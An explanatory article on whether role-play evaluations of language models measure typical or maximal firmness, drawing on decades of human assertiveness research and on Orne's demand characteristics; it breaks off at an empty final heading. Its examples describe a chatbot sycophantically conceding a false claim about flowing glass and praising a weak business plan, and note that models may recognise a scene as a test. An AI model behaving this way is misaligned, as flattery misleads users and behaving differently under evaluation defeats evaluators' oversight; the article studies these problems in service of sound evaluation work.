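# Do role-play tests of language models measure typical or maximal behaviour?

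## What is the difference between typical and maximal behaviour?

In a role-play test, a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) responds within an invented scene or as an assigned character. Developers and outside researchers use these tests to find out how firmly a model refuses a harmful request, or how well it keeps to a correct answer when a user pressures it. The results could reflect either typical or maximal behaviour, as psychologists found when they used role-play to test people's assertiveness. Typical behaviour is what a person or model does on average in ordinary circumstances, when nobody has asked for its best or its worst. Maximal behaviour is the most of some behaviour that a person or model shows when instructed or pressed to show it.

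Suppose a user tells a chatbot that old window panes are thicker at the bottom because glass slowly flows. The model explains why this is false. The user answers that his chemistry teacher taught him otherwise, and the model apologises and agrees with him. An evaluator then starts a new conversation, tells the model to play a stern examiner, and repeats the claim and the objection. This time the model keeps to its correct answer, so it is unclear which result describes the model.

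The plain chat is one sample of what the model does without special instructions, and the examiner scene shows what a single instruction can get it to do. Predicting how the model will respond to the next thousand users with a mistaken belief requires the first kind of evidence, from many conversations. A company wondering whether it could build an exam tutor on the model may care more about the second kind.

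### Cronbach's distinction and the three conditions

In 1949 and again in 1960, the American psychologist Lee Cronbach divided tests into tests of maximum performance and tests of typical performance. In a test of maximum performance, such as a bookkeeping exam, the tester encourages everyone to earn the best score they can. A test of typical performance is meant to measure "not what the person can do but what he does" (Cronbach, quoted in Klehe and Latham, 2008, *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*). Cronbach's example was courtesy at work. An applicant can be polite for the length of an interview, but the employer cares whether she stays polite in her daily work.

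The Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015) classifies most intelligence tests as measures of maximal behaviour, and tests of personality, interests and attitudes as measures of typical behaviour. Testers usually measure typical behaviour by asking people what they would commonly do. This method works poorly for language models. Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, cite studies in which models' answers to personality questionnaires shifted under minor rewording and did not predict what the models did. Evaluators therefore have to observe models' behaviour, and the circumstances in which they observe it matter a great deal.

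In 1988 the industrial psychologists Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli carried Cronbach's distinction over from tests to work itself. They held that a worker's performance is maximal under three conditions, which Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, set out with the reason for each:

1. The worker knows that somebody is evaluating her, so she has little choice but to turn to the task.
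2. She has received an instruction to do her best and accepts it, so she puts in full effort.
3. The observation is short enough for her to keep her attention up until it ends.

Performance is typical when a worker hardly thinks about being observed, has not been told to excel, and is measured by her average over a long period, including times when she makes less effort.

Typical and maximal behaviour are the ends of a continuum, so one situation can only be more or less maximal than another. Klehe and Latham, for example, had MBA students rate one another's teamwork and counted a five-day period as the maximal condition, whereas earlier researchers had used minutes, hours or at most a couple of days. A test may mislead if it is more or less maximal than the behaviour it is meant to predict. Klehe and Latham cite Campbell's 1990 argument that employers who hire on a test of maximal performance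 may for that reason learn little about how the new employee will work on an ordinary day.

The stern-examiner test is much closer to measuring maximal behaviour than typical behaviour, with the maximum here being how firm the model can be. The evaluator's instruction nearly states the desired behaviour, the model follows it, and the test ends after two replies. The first condition depends on whether the model can recognise the scene as a test, which varies with the model and the prompt. The plain chat is closer to measuring typical behaviour, but doesn't fully do so because an evaluator wrote it and it is just as short.

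One part of the human account may not apply to language models. The three conditions make people try harder, so the remaining differences between people are mostly differences in ability. Telling a model to play an examiner may only change which answer fits the role, without making the model try harder.

### Three formats of role-play test

In a scenario role-play, the model acts as an AI system in a fictional deployment, and the prompt doesn't say what character it should have. For example, this prompt doesn't tell the model whether to be firm or soft: "You are the assistant that handles returns for Larkfield, an online furniture shop. A customer writes that one of your colleagues promised her a refund after the deadline. The records show no such promise. Write your reply."

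An instructed persona is a character or trait that the prompt tells the model to adopt, such as "You are an examiner of the old school. You are blunt, and you never change a mark because a candidate is upset." In such a prompt, the evaluator supplies much of the behaviour she then scores.

A simulated user is a script or a second model that plays the human side of the conversation. If it is a model, it receives the acting instructions, such as "Play a student who is certain that glass flows. Object five times, and sound more annoyed each time." The model under test receives only the student's messages, which look like a real student's if the imitation is good.

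Evaluators often combine the formats, and some test items fall between them. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) draws on 371 items that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025, each of which gives the model a role and a situation. The role is an employee in 38 items, an applicant in 20, a driver in 18 and simply "You" in 32. A role such as "tenant" specifies who is speaking but not how firm the tenant is, so such an item falls between a scenario and a persona. The items are not written to be realistic, and they look very much like tests.

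### Refusal and pushback

Firmness is how often and how long a model maintains a refusal or pushback under pressure. Refusal and pushback need separate scores. Refusal is declining to do what the user asks, such as forging a sick note. Pushback is disagreeing with the user, or keeping to a correct answer or sound judgement under pressure, as in the dispute about glass.

A model can be good at refusing requests and bad at pushing back on users, and a score that combines the two hides the difference. The model might refuse to forge a note as firmly at the fifth request as at the first, yet tell someone with a hopeless business plan that the plan is excellent. This is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. A model can also push back without refusing anything, for instance by drafting the resignation letter a user wants and adding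 that resigning looks like a mistake.

A stern voice is not evidence of firmness either. Brennan and Cheong built seventeen characters on one underlying model and asked each the same set of questions. The characters differed sharply in tone and humour, but all of them correctly answered the questions that had verifiable answers. An examiner persona could likewise sound unbending and still concede the point. Brennan and Cheong therefore want evaluators to score whether the model kept its substantive answer, and to run a calm version of each scenario without pressure. Without the calm version, evaluators can't tell whether a model gave in to pressure or was wrong from the start.

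### Typical and maximal firmness as numbers

Let f(x, i) be the chance that a model holds its position on prompt x under instruction i, where "holds" might mean that it still gives the correct answer after three objections. Let p(x) be the share of prompt x in ordinary use, that is, among the conversations and tasks that real users bring to a deployed model. Then:

Typical firmness = Σ p(x) · f(x, no instruction)

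Maximal firmness over a set S of instructions = the largest value, for any single i in S, of Σ p(x) · f(x, i)

Typical firmness is the average over ordinary prompts, and maximal firmness is the highest average that any instruction in a stated set can produce over those prompts. The figures below are invented, for a model that meets only three situations, and the user is wrong in all three.

| Situation | Share of use | No instruction | Stern examiner | Patient tutor | Devoted fan |
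|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User insists that glass flows | 50% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| User defends a sum with an error in it | 30% | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| User wants praise for a weak business plan | 20% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Typical firmness is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.58. Maximal firmness over the three personas is 0.83, which the examiner reaches. The devoted fan is the most yielding persona, at 0.33, so "maximal" is ambiguous unless it is clear whether it means firmest or most yielding. This could well be the model that gave in about glass at the start of this section, since it gives in on that claim one time in five and the user may have seen one of those times.

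The maximum depends on both the model and the set of instructions. It would drop from 0.83 to 0.76 without the examiner, and a better-worded persona might raise it. It is also the maximum for a single instruction used across all the prompts. Picking the best persona separately for each row would give 0.89, which no single instruction in the table reaches.

A weakness of typical firmness is that it depends on the share of each situation. An evaluator who wrote equal numbers of each situation would report 0.50 for the same model. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, make the same criticism of existing tests of model tendencies, whose single summary scores depend on the mix of situations in the benchmark.

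"No instruction" means that the evaluator has added none. If a tutoring company ships the model with the examiner prompt already in place, its customers use the model with that prompt every day, so 0.83 is the typical figure for that product.

### Capability and propensity

Maximal testing developed around abilities, where more is clearly better. Firmness is different because more of it is not clearly better. It is also a propensity, meaning something a system tends to do, rather than a capability, which is something it can do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to introduce a set of 28 propensities. The set does not include firmness, but agreeableness and conformity come closest.

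Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the contrast a mathematical form. They start from item response theory, the branch of test statistics that models the chance of success on a single question. For a capability the chance is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the system's level of capability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a sets how sharply the chance climbs around b. Raising θ always raises P. For a propensity, each question has a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and the chance is

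P = A · σ(a′(θ − l)) · σ(a′(u − θ)).

The first σ lowers the chance when there is too little of the propensity, and the second lowers it when there is too much. The factor A raises the peak to exactly 1 in the middle of the band, and a′ is the slope a, made steeper when the band is narrow. At either limit of the band, the chance is about one half. The paper's example is a choice between a sure $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A reckless chooser would wrongly pick the chance of $500, and a timid one would wrongly take the sure $10.

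Firmness follows the second formula. It can be scored from −3 (gives way to anything) to +3 (never moves). When a user's objection is half right, a good reply concedes one part and holds the other. If the band runs from −1 to +1 and a = 1, the chance of a good reply is 1.00 at firmness 0, 0.57 at +1 and 0.07 at +2. Without an upper limit, the formula reduces to the capability curve, and the chances at the same three levels would be 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95.

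A model at the far end of that scale refuses to tell a nurse the maximum safe dose of a drug, and defends its arithmetic after the user has found the mistake. The firmest setting is therefore not the best one. The table above favours the examiner because the user is wrong in every row, so holding out is always right. If the table included a few rows in which the user was right, the examiner's stubbornness might start to count against it.

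Capability still affects the measurement, because a model cannot keep to a correct answer it never had, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues deliberately wrote easy questions. Setting the limits of each question's range is harder. For the later battery, one model wrote the questions, each with an intended range, and a second model judged the range without seeing the intended one. Romero and colleagues found that the two ranges matched on both limits in 30.5% of 8,374 questions and came within one level in 83.2%. An error of one level matters, since in the example of the half-right user it is the difference between a chance of 0.57 and one of 0.07.

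Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also measured default and instructed behaviour on the same questions. They ran twelve models with no system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) and then with seven prompts, each asking for a different level of a trait from −3 to +3. They did not test firmness, but their results for risk aversion, one of four traits they did test, show why an instructed score cannot stand in for a default. Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.3, two of Meta's open models, followed the instructions closely, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 between the level requested and the level measured. Without a system prompt, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79, close to the reckless end, and Llama 3.3 scored 0.78, on the cautious side of neutral. Even these default scores come from multiple-choice questions written for a test, so they are typical only by comparison with the instructed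 scores.

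## What did role-play tests of assertiveness measure in people?

During the 1970s and 1980s, clinical psychologists used role-play to test assertiveness, meaning how readily a person refuses an unreasonable demand, asks someone to behave differently, or openly expresses pleasure or gratitude. Therapists were teaching assertiveness to students and psychiatric patients, and they needed to know who lacked it and whether the lessons worked. Following clients around to observe them in real situations was impractical, so they staged situations such as someone pushing in front of the client in a queue. They argued for decades about whether people behaved similarly in role-play and in real life.

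### How the tests worked

*Heterosocial vs. heterointeractive skills* (Scott, 1986) describes the Simulated Social Interaction Test, in which a narrator asks the subject to imagine a party where a woman has been watching him all evening. A confederate (a research assistant playing a part) then introduces herself, and the subject continues the conversation. Assertiveness tests often replace the introduction with a demand. In an invented example, the narrator says that the subject has queued for forty minutes to buy a concert ticket, and the confederate says, "You don't mind if I go ahead of you, do you? I'm in a rush." The subject answers aloud while a tape recorder or camera runs, and raters score the tape afterwards.

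The subject plays himself, so the test is a scenario role-play. Most laboratories kept the exchanges brief. The revised Behavioral Assertiveness Test of 1975 had 32 scenes, each with one prepared line from the confederate and a short reply from the subject. Scott cites evidence that longer role-plays are more valid, but notes that researchers struggled to keep confederates consistent after the first line.

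Raters gave each reply one overall mark or separate marks for details such as eye contact, loudness, the delay before answering and whether the subject complied. The choice affected the results. In *Behavioral components of assertion*, Kolotkin, Wielkiewicz and colleagues (1984) found that an overall rating consistently distinguished their groups of subjects, while no consistent set of details did. In *Measuring Social Anxiety Utilizing Role-Play*, Jackson (1982) had two sets of raters score the same videotapes of 55 students for anxiety. One set used a checklist of visible signs and the other gave a general impression, and the two scores were unrelated.

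Scores also depended on the scene. Eisler, Hersen, Miller and Blanchard tested 60 male psychiatric patients with the 32 scenes, and Jackson reports that the men were more assertive towards strangers than towards people they knew. In scenes of conflict, they stood up to women more than to men. Eisler and colleagues concluded that a person may be assertive in one setting and not in another. An average over the 32 scenes therefore depends on the mix of scenes the designers chose.

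### "As you normally would" and "as if trained"

*Effects of situational demand in the role-play assessment of assertive behavior* reports the experiment closest to the question of typical and maximal behaviour. The researchers gave assertive and nonassertive people scenes of known difficulty. Under the low-demand instruction, subjects replied as they normally would. Under the high-demand instruction, they replied as if they had just completed an extensive course of assertiveness training. Some subjects had the high-demand instruction first and others second.

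The experiment had three results:

1. Subjects were more assertive under the high-demand instruction than under the low-demand one.
2. Their assertiveness varied with the difficulty of the scene.
3. Subjects' own reports of how assertive they were predicted their behaviour only when the scenes were easy or the demand was low, and when the high-demand instruction had come first.

The third result is odd. Perhaps subjects who had just played a graduate of a training course could compare themselves with that role, which gave "normally" a definite meaning. Those who were told "as you normally would" at the outset may have given the reply they thought proper. The published summary doesn't settle the matter, but the result suggests that asking people to behave normally is not enough to make them do so.

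The researchers concluded that role-plays tend to measure maximal rather than typical performance. The first result doesn't establish this by itself, and in one respect it is evidence against it. If subjects became more assertive when the instruction changed, their "normal" replies were below their maximum. The result does show that people can be more assertive on request, within minutes and without training. To show that the "normal" replies were already more assertive than everyday conduct, researchers would need to compare them with how people behave when they haven't been told they are being tested.

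Other experimenters also raised scores by changing the instructions. Nietzel and Bernstein reported in 1976 that subjects were more assertive when told to be assertive than when told to reply naturally. In 1980 Westefeld, Galassi and Galassi divided 80 students who had scored low on an assertiveness questionnaire into eight groups. The groups differed in whether they knew what kinds of scene were coming, whether they knew what counted as an effective reply, and whether the experimenters told them to act normally or effectively. According to Jackson, students generally behaved more assertively when given explicit instructions and criteria than when told to act normally. Knowing what kinds of scene were coming lowered their pulse rates but did not make the content of their replies more assertive.

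The students were all unassertive, yet a therapist who tested them with the "effective" wording might have concluded that some needed no help.

The effect of demand was less general than these studies imply. Martinez-Diaz and Edelstein (1979), in *Multivariate Effects of Demand Characteristics on the Analogue Assessment of Heterosocial Competence*, tested how well male students dealt with women. They told some that the session was an assessment before treatment and others that it was an experiment, and they separately varied whether the instructions asked for competent behaviour. The stated purpose had a highly significant effect on the sixteen measures combined, but only three showed an effect individually, and two of those were questionnaires. The men's beliefs about the purpose apparently changed how they described themselves more than how they talked.

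### Average level and rank order

A role-play test can misrepresent people in two separate ways. It can make everyone look firmer than they are, which is an error in the average level. It can also rank people in the wrong order, so that the firmest person in the test is not the firmest in daily life. The invented figures below show how many unreasonable requests each of four people refused, out of six in daily life and then six more in one of two role-play tests.

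| Person | Daily life | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Owen | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Marta | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Joe | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Average | 2.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Correlation with daily life | | 1.00 | −0.25 |

Both tests overstate the average by one refusal. Test A is useful because subtracting one from each score gives the true figure, but nobody could use Test B to decide which of the four needs assertiveness training. The tests differ in how their scores correlate with the true figures. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two sets of scores have no linear relation.

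An experiment that compares one group in a role-play with another group in real life can reveal the first error but not the second. A study that reports only correlations has the opposite limitation. Much of the disagreement in this literature eases when the two kinds of result are considered separately.

### Were people firmer in the role-play?

In 1979, Higgins, Alonso and Pendleton ran the cleanest test of average level, which Jackson describes in detail. Fifty-two students took part for research credit. The experimenter told each student that a second participant was late, and later that this person still had not arrived. He told half the students that a colleague would come in to speak to them, that what she said would not be real, and that they should respond as if it were. He told the other half only that she would come in.

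The colleague told both groups that they would get no credit because the other participant had failed to appear. She then made as many as six requests, supposedly to arrange another appointment, each more reasonable than the last. She stopped when the student agreed to one or had refused all six. The students who knew it was a role-play refused more quickly, and raters judged them more assertive overall. Those who thought the situation was real were more passive and compliant.

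The two groups faced the same person and the same requests, so the difference must come from the announcement that the scene was unreal. It is less clear why the announcement had this effect. The role-players may have been showing their best behaviour to an observer, as the maximal account would suggest. The difference may also have arisen because they had nothing to lose by refusing, whereas the other students believed that their credit was at stake and that a real person was waiting for help. The distinction matters for test design because the second explanation predicts that a role-play with real consequences would produce more ordinary behaviour, even if subjects knew that someone was watching.

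Evidence on the second explanation is limited and conflicting. Caldwell (1977) found that 32 unassertive people replied more assertively to recorded voices than to a live role-player, as one would expect if the presence of a real person makes refusing harder. Galassi and Galassi (1976) compared live and taped scenes with 48 unassertive students and found that the students' anxiety differed between the formats, but the content of their replies did not.

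Segrin (1998) studied how assessment procedures affect the relationship between paper-and-pencil and behavioural measures of social skill, using a design that separated pretending from being observed. He placed each of 221 students in one of three situations. One group acted out a role-play, and a second had a conversation to get acquainted. Both groups had instructions and knew they were being observed. The third group waited with another person, without being told to talk and without knowing that anyone was watching.

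Students in the first two groups scored higher on several measures of social skill than those in the waiting group. The get-acquainted conversation involved no pretence, so students could score higher without pretending. They did have an instruction and an observer, two of the three conditions for maximal performance that Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli set out. Segrin's design varied the two together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

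His students also differed from one another most in the waiting period. This fits the theory of maximal performance, which holds that people look more alike when everybody is making an effort. It is a problem for a tester who wants to know how people differ, because they differ least in the situations where she can most easily observe them. Students' questionnaire reports of their state at the time closely matched their behaviour in the waiting period, but not in the role-play or the get-acquainted conversation.

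One study found that role-played behaviour was typical. Warren and Gilner (1978) tested how 41 dating or married couples expressed tenderness. Each person responded to taped scenes, and their partner rated the recorded responses. Jackson reports that the ratings supported the test and that the responses resembled what the couples usually did at home. However, the partners' ratings were based on memory, and nobody observed the couples at home. Tenderness may also be easier to role-play realistically than refusal, because the scene puts no pressure on the person to give in.

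### Did role-plays identify the firmer people?

The studies of rank order disagree more widely. The most favourable figure comes from Borgatta, who compared actual and role-played behaviour in military personnel in 1955 and found a correlation of 0.76, according to Scott. The two measures therefore shared 58% of their variation (0.76 squared). Borgatta concluded that role-playing provides the same kind of information as real situations.

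Later researchers who tested assertiveness rarely came near that figure. Burkhart, Green and Harrison (1979) had subjects answer taped scenes as though they were in them. About two weeks later, a confederate telephoned each subject, claimed to be on the same psychology course, and asked for help preparing for a test. Jackson reports no significant correlation between behaviour on the telephone and either the role-play or the questionnaires. The role-play agreed moderately with the questionnaires, but only on "negative" assertion, such as refusing or confronting someone. Scores for negative assertion also had little relation to those for "positive" assertion, such as giving praise.

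Bellack and Hersen examined whether role-play tests of social skill were valid in a 1978 paper with Turner and a 1979 paper with Lamparski. They also studied how role-playing related to assertiveness in natural surroundings in another 1979 paper with Turner. *The Validity of Role Play Tests for Assessing Social Skills in Children* (Van Hasselt, Hersen and Bellack, 1981) compared the role-plays of 42 children aged eight to ten with observations of them in natural settings and ratings by their classmates and teachers. Most of the correlations were quite low. The children's scores were also unstable when they retook the test, so the test could not have predicted much.

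Research on aggression found a similar gap between role-play and behaviour. Leibowitz (1968) asked 38 male students to respond to scenes designed to provoke them, and to choose the strength of electric shocks that they wrongly believed another man would receive. According to Jackson, the students' role-play scores rose with their scores on a self-report hostility questionnaire but were unrelated to the strength of the shocks they chose.

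### Curran's objections

Low correlations do not always mean that a role-play test is at fault. Curran (1978), in *Comments on Bellack, Hersen, and Turner's paper on the validity of role-play tests*, considered the first of these studies a step in the right direction but found its results hard to interpret. He objected to the sample of subjects, to thin descriptions of how the judges were trained and what some of their ratings meant, and to the use of different media for the observations being compared. He also doubted that the researchers had chosen suitable situations for observing the behaviour. Most of these faults could lower a correlation even if people behaved identically in both settings. Bellack, Hersen and Turner replied in a two-page note whose title contrasted "suggestive" with "definitive" data.

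The last objection applies especially to the telephone studies, because one call cannot establish what a person typically does. A student who usually refuses might help this caller because she happens to be free that evening. Burkhart, Green and Harrison suspected that their own call was too narrow to represent assertiveness as a whole. Their role-play failed to predict how students responded to that call, but it might still have predicted what they usually did.

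Penn, Mueser and colleagues (1995), in *Relations between social skills and ward behavior in chronic schizophrenia*, had a better measure of ordinary conduct. Ward staff rated how each of 28 long-stay patients had behaved over the past month. Separately, each patient had two three-minute conversations with confederates playing new volunteers on the ward. Patients were told to get to know each visitor and to respond as if he or she really were a volunteer. Raters who did not know the patients scored videotapes of the conversations.

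Only 8 of the 36 correlations between role-play skills and ward behaviour were statistically significant. The largest, between clear speech and activity on the ward, had a magnitude of 0.43. Better overall skill in the role-play was associated with less inappropriate behaviour (0.37) but had little relation to how well patients mixed socially (0.14). Neither eye contact nor the expression of feeling significantly predicted ward behaviour.

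Disagreement between raters explains only a small part of this. Random error in two measures shrinks the correlation between them, and the standard correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second).

Penn and colleagues report inter-rater reliabilities of 0.78 for overall skill, 0.73 for social mixing and 0.68 for inappropriate behaviour. Correcting for this unreliability raises the size of the correlation between overall skill and social mixing from 0.14 to 0.19, and between overall skill and inappropriate behaviour from 0.37 to 0.51. Even with perfect raters, the role-play would have been a poor predictor of which patients mixed well.

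Penn and colleagues point out that an institution restricts what patients can do, which leaves less variation for any test to predict. This may partly explain the weak relation between role-play skill and behaviour on the ward. They cite stronger relations between role-play skill and life in the community among less severely ill patients. Psychiatrists and psychologists therefore had reason to keep using the method in schizophrenia. Bellack, an early critic of the method, later defended it. In *Psychometric Characteristics of Role-Play Assessments of Social Skill in Schizophrenia*, Bellack, Brown and Thomas-Lohrman (2006) examined data from five large studies that used one such test, the Maryland Assessment of Social Competence. They asked whether raters agreed, how scores were distributed, how many scenes and behaviours a test needed, and whether a patient's behaviour was stable over time.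 They concluded that the test had good psychometric properties, and that similar tests probably did too. This answers the complaint that role-play scores are unreliable, but a reliable test can still measure maximal behaviour, and they did not examine whether patients behaved the same way outside the test.

### People who did worse in the role-play

A study by Schwartz and Gottman (1976) is evidence against the idea that role-plays measure the most a person can do. They tested whether 101 people of differing assertiveness knew what a good reply would be, whether they could deliver one when the situation was hypothetical, and how they replied in a role-play of the situation itself. The unassertive subjects knew the right reply as well as the others did and could deliver it when the situation was hypothetical, but they did worse in the role-play.

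These people therefore performed below their maximum in the role-play, and the hypothetical task came closer to measuring that maximum. They knew what to say but could not say it when someone seemed to be pressing them, so they presumably had the same difficulty outside the laboratory. A sufficiently lifelike role-play can evidently reproduce some of the difficulty people have in everyday life.

In *Pandora's box reopened?* (1979), Curran defined social skills as capabilities that a tester infers from performance, and warned that thoughts and emotional states also affect performance. A firm reply in a role-play therefore shows that the person has the capability, but a weak reply could mean either that they don't know what to say or that they are too anxious to say it. Curran also recommended that psychologists learn from intelligence testing, which measures maximal performance. Moisan-Thomas,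 in *Cross-Situational Assessment of Heterosocial Performance*, likewise said that role-plays assess "performance capability". Some users of these tests had therefore been trying to measure capability all along, and only those who took the scores as a record of what people did drew the wrong conclusion.

### What the scores can support

The evidence suggests that people are, on average, least firm when they think the situation is real, firmer in a role-play, and firmer still when the instructions ask for firmness. No experiment described here put the same people through all three conditions, so this order is inferred by combining the experiment by Higgins and colleagues with the studies of instructions. The sizes of the differences are unknown and probably vary with the scene. The differences also seem to be smaller, or absent, for behaviour such as tenderness.

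Studies agree less on whether role-play tests rank people in the same order as their everyday behaviour does, with results ranging from Borgatta's 0.76 to no detectable relation. The low figures partly reflect poor measures of everyday behaviour, but the ward study suggests that better measures would not remove the problem. A psychologist therefore cannot estimate a client's usual assertiveness by subtracting a fixed amount from his role-play score to allow for the artificial setting.

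Role-play tests may be better at comparing groups than at predicting how a particular person will behave. McFall and Marston (1970) trained unassertive students by having them rehearse difficult situations, then tested them with sixteen taped scenes. Two weeks later, a confederate posing as a magazine salesman telephoned each student and tried to sell a subscription. Jackson reports the same pattern of results on the telephone as in the role-plays, with the trained students ahead of the untrained ones in both, so the role-play could detect the effect of training.

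Because role-plays tend to make people look firmer than they are, a firm reply is weak evidence that someone is firm in daily life. Giving way in a role-play is stronger evidence that someone gives way to real requests, because they did so even though the request was pretend and refusing had no consequences.

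## Why do people behave differently when they know they are being tested?

People who know they are being tested may try harder, and they may also act on a guess about what the tester wants to see. A learner driver taking her driving test does both. She makes an extra effort to watch the road, so she drives better than usual during the test. She also turns her whole head towards the mirror, because she has heard that examiners fail people whose mirror checks they don't notice. This habit depends on her belief about the test, and she would stop if she learned that her examiner didn't care about mirrors.

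People who know they are being tested may try harder, which moves their scores towards the best they can do. They may also guess what the tester wants, which can move their scores in either direction, depending on what they guess and whether they want to comply. These effects are hard to separate in the assertiveness role-plays of the 1970s and 1980s. A subject who firmly refused to let someone jump the queue may have made a special effort to speak up, guessed from the scene that the psychologist was interested in firmness, or both.

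### Trying harder

Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli, who proposed the three conditions for maximal performance, measured both kinds of performance in supermarket cashiers. Electronic tills recorded how fast each cashier worked on ordinary shifts, and the researchers separately timed the cashiers on a test in which they were asked to do their best. In two samples, of 635 and 735 people, speed on the test correlated only weakly with speed on ordinary shifts, so a store that hired the fastest people on the test would have missed many of those who were fastest from week to week.

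Klehe and Anderson add that supervisors' ratings of the cashiers were more closely related to their maximal than to their typical speed and accuracy. This makes sense if people work harder whenever a supervisor is close enough to judge them. Supervisors' ratings, which seem to record ordinary conduct, may therefore partly measure maximal performance.

Klehe and Anderson tested earlier researchers' assumption that people try harder under maximal conditions. They had 138 students spend an hour and a half looking up the prices of computer parts on the websites of two real retailers. The task was designed to be tedious, and eight other students quit before the end. The computers had games and open internet access. The students worked alone, except that after about 45 minutes the experimenter came in, watched for five minutes and left. Nobody told the students to work faster. If they asked why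 the experimenter was there, the answer was "just checking how you're doing".

| | First period, alone | Five minutes, watched | Last period, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on the task | 70% | 82% | 59% |
| Task-related clicks per minute | 9.54 | 10.63 | 7.87 |
| Correct prices found per minute | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Efficiency of search strategy | 1.29 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

The students found prices about a quarter faster while the experimenter watched than they did afterwards. Practice cannot explain this, because they slowed down again once they were alone, even though they had practised more by then. But they searched less efficiently under observation than in the last period, and Klehe and Anderson suspect that the experimenter distracted them or made them nervous. Being watched therefore increased the students' effort and output, but did not maximise every part of their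 performance.

When students were watched, their output was also more closely related to their knowledge and less closely related to the share of time they spent on the task. Scores on a test of relevant knowledge correlated 0.33 and 0.25 with output in the two unwatched periods, and 0.50 in the watched one. For time on task, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.55 in the unwatched periods, and 0.41 in the watched one.

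This agrees with the theory of maximal performance. The theory also implies that students should differ less in effort when watched, but time on task varied about as much under observation (a standard deviation of 24 percentage points) as in the two unwatched periods (24 and 21), so some students evidently spent time off task even with the experimenter in the room.

Other studies disagree about how far maximal conditions remove differences in motivation. Klehe and Latham found that ability and motivation both predicted typical performance, but only ability predicted maximum performance. Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2017) found that ability mattered more than motivation for work-related tasks in laboratories, but that the two mattered about equally for job performance. A short laboratory test may therefore favour able people who would do less well over a year.

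Pooled across studies, the correlation between typical and maximum job performance is 0.42. The figure varies with the complexity of the task, the type of measure and the setting of the study, but differences in timing have little effect on it. If both kinds of performance are in standard deviations from the average, then for a person whose best performance is x,

expected ordinary performance = 0.42 · x

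spread around that expectation = √(1 − 0.42²) ≈ 0.91.

A cashier who is one standard deviation above average at her best is therefore expected to be only 0.42 standard deviations above average in ordinary work. The standard deviation around that forecast is 0.91, nearly as large as the 1 for cashiers who haven't been tested. Suppose that cashiers handle an average of 20 items a minute on ordinary shifts, with a standard deviation of 4. The forecast for this cashier is then 21.7 items a minute. If scores follow a normal distribution, about two thirds of cashiers with her test result would handle between 18 and 25 items a minute, and nearly one in three would be slower than average.

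The correlation describes how people rank, so it does not show how much everyone's output drops when the test ends. It was also measured in job performance, where trying harder has a clear meaning. Refusing someone who jumps the queue takes a few seconds and little concentration. A person can still steel herself to do it, but what she thinks the tester wants may affect this kind of behaviour more than how hard she tries.

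### Guessing what the test is for

The psychiatrist Martin Orne came across this problem while studying hypnosis, when he was looking for a task so dull or pointless that people would refuse to do it unless they were hypnotised. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes how he failed to find one. In one attempt, the experimenter gave subjects about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions. He took away their watches and told them to keep working until he returned. One subject was still working after five and a half hours, when the experimenter gave up waiting.

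He then made the task more absurd. After each sheet, subjects picked up a card with their next instruction, which was always to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start another. They still went on for hours. When Orne's team asked why, the subjects said they had taken it for an endurance test or something similar.

Orne also asked some acquaintances for a favour and, when they agreed, told them to do five push-ups. They typically asked "Why?", while another group, who had agreed to take part in an experiment and were given the same instruction, typically asked "Where?"

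Orne's trials were informal, with three or four people in each group, and they don't show that subjects will do anything a psychologist asks. Klehe and Anderson's students also had a tedious task, and their effort declined within an hour and a half. This may be because Orne's subjects thought the study was about their persistence, whereas the students had heard that theirs compared ways of presenting information on the internet.

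Orne argued that most volunteers want the research to succeed and want to be a "good subject", so they try to work out what the experimenter hopes to show and behave accordingly. He called the cues they use "demand characteristics". These include campus rumours, the wording of the recruitment notice, the laboratory itself and the procedure. For instance, a subject who takes the same test before and after a treatment can tell that the experimenter expects her score to change. Orne believed that subjects played their part largely without being aware of it, rather than simply faking.

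Orne's best evidence came from an experiment with Karl Scheibe on sensory deprivation, in which researchers isolate people from sights and sounds and look for signs of mental disturbance. Orne and Scheibe put subjects through the frightening formalities of such a study without the deprivation. Subjects signed release forms and then spent four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, iced water, a sandwich and a red panic button. Ten control subjects spent four hours in the same room without the button, after the experimenters told them that they were controls. On 13 of 14 measures, the people who expected deprivation were more affected than the controls, as Orne had predicted. Six of the differences were significant at the 10% level, a lenient standard, but a test of all the measures together gave a much stronger result (p = 0.001).

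A role-play of assertiveness contains many such cues. Even a subject who doesn't know the researchers' hypothesis can see that the scene is about standing up for himself.

Some people who work out the purpose of a test don't go along with it. Orne suspected that cues are most powerful when they convey the purpose without being obvious. If subjects fully realise what the experimenter wants, they may try so hard to be honest that they bias the result the other way. Later psychologists described the negativistic subject, who tries to defeat the hypothesis, and the indifferent subject, who doesn't care about it. Scribbr's *Demand Characteristics*, a guide for students, also lists the apprehensive participant, who worries about how the researcher will judge her. In an assertiveness test, she might be firm to seem competent, or polite to seem nice.

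### How much do people act on their guesses?

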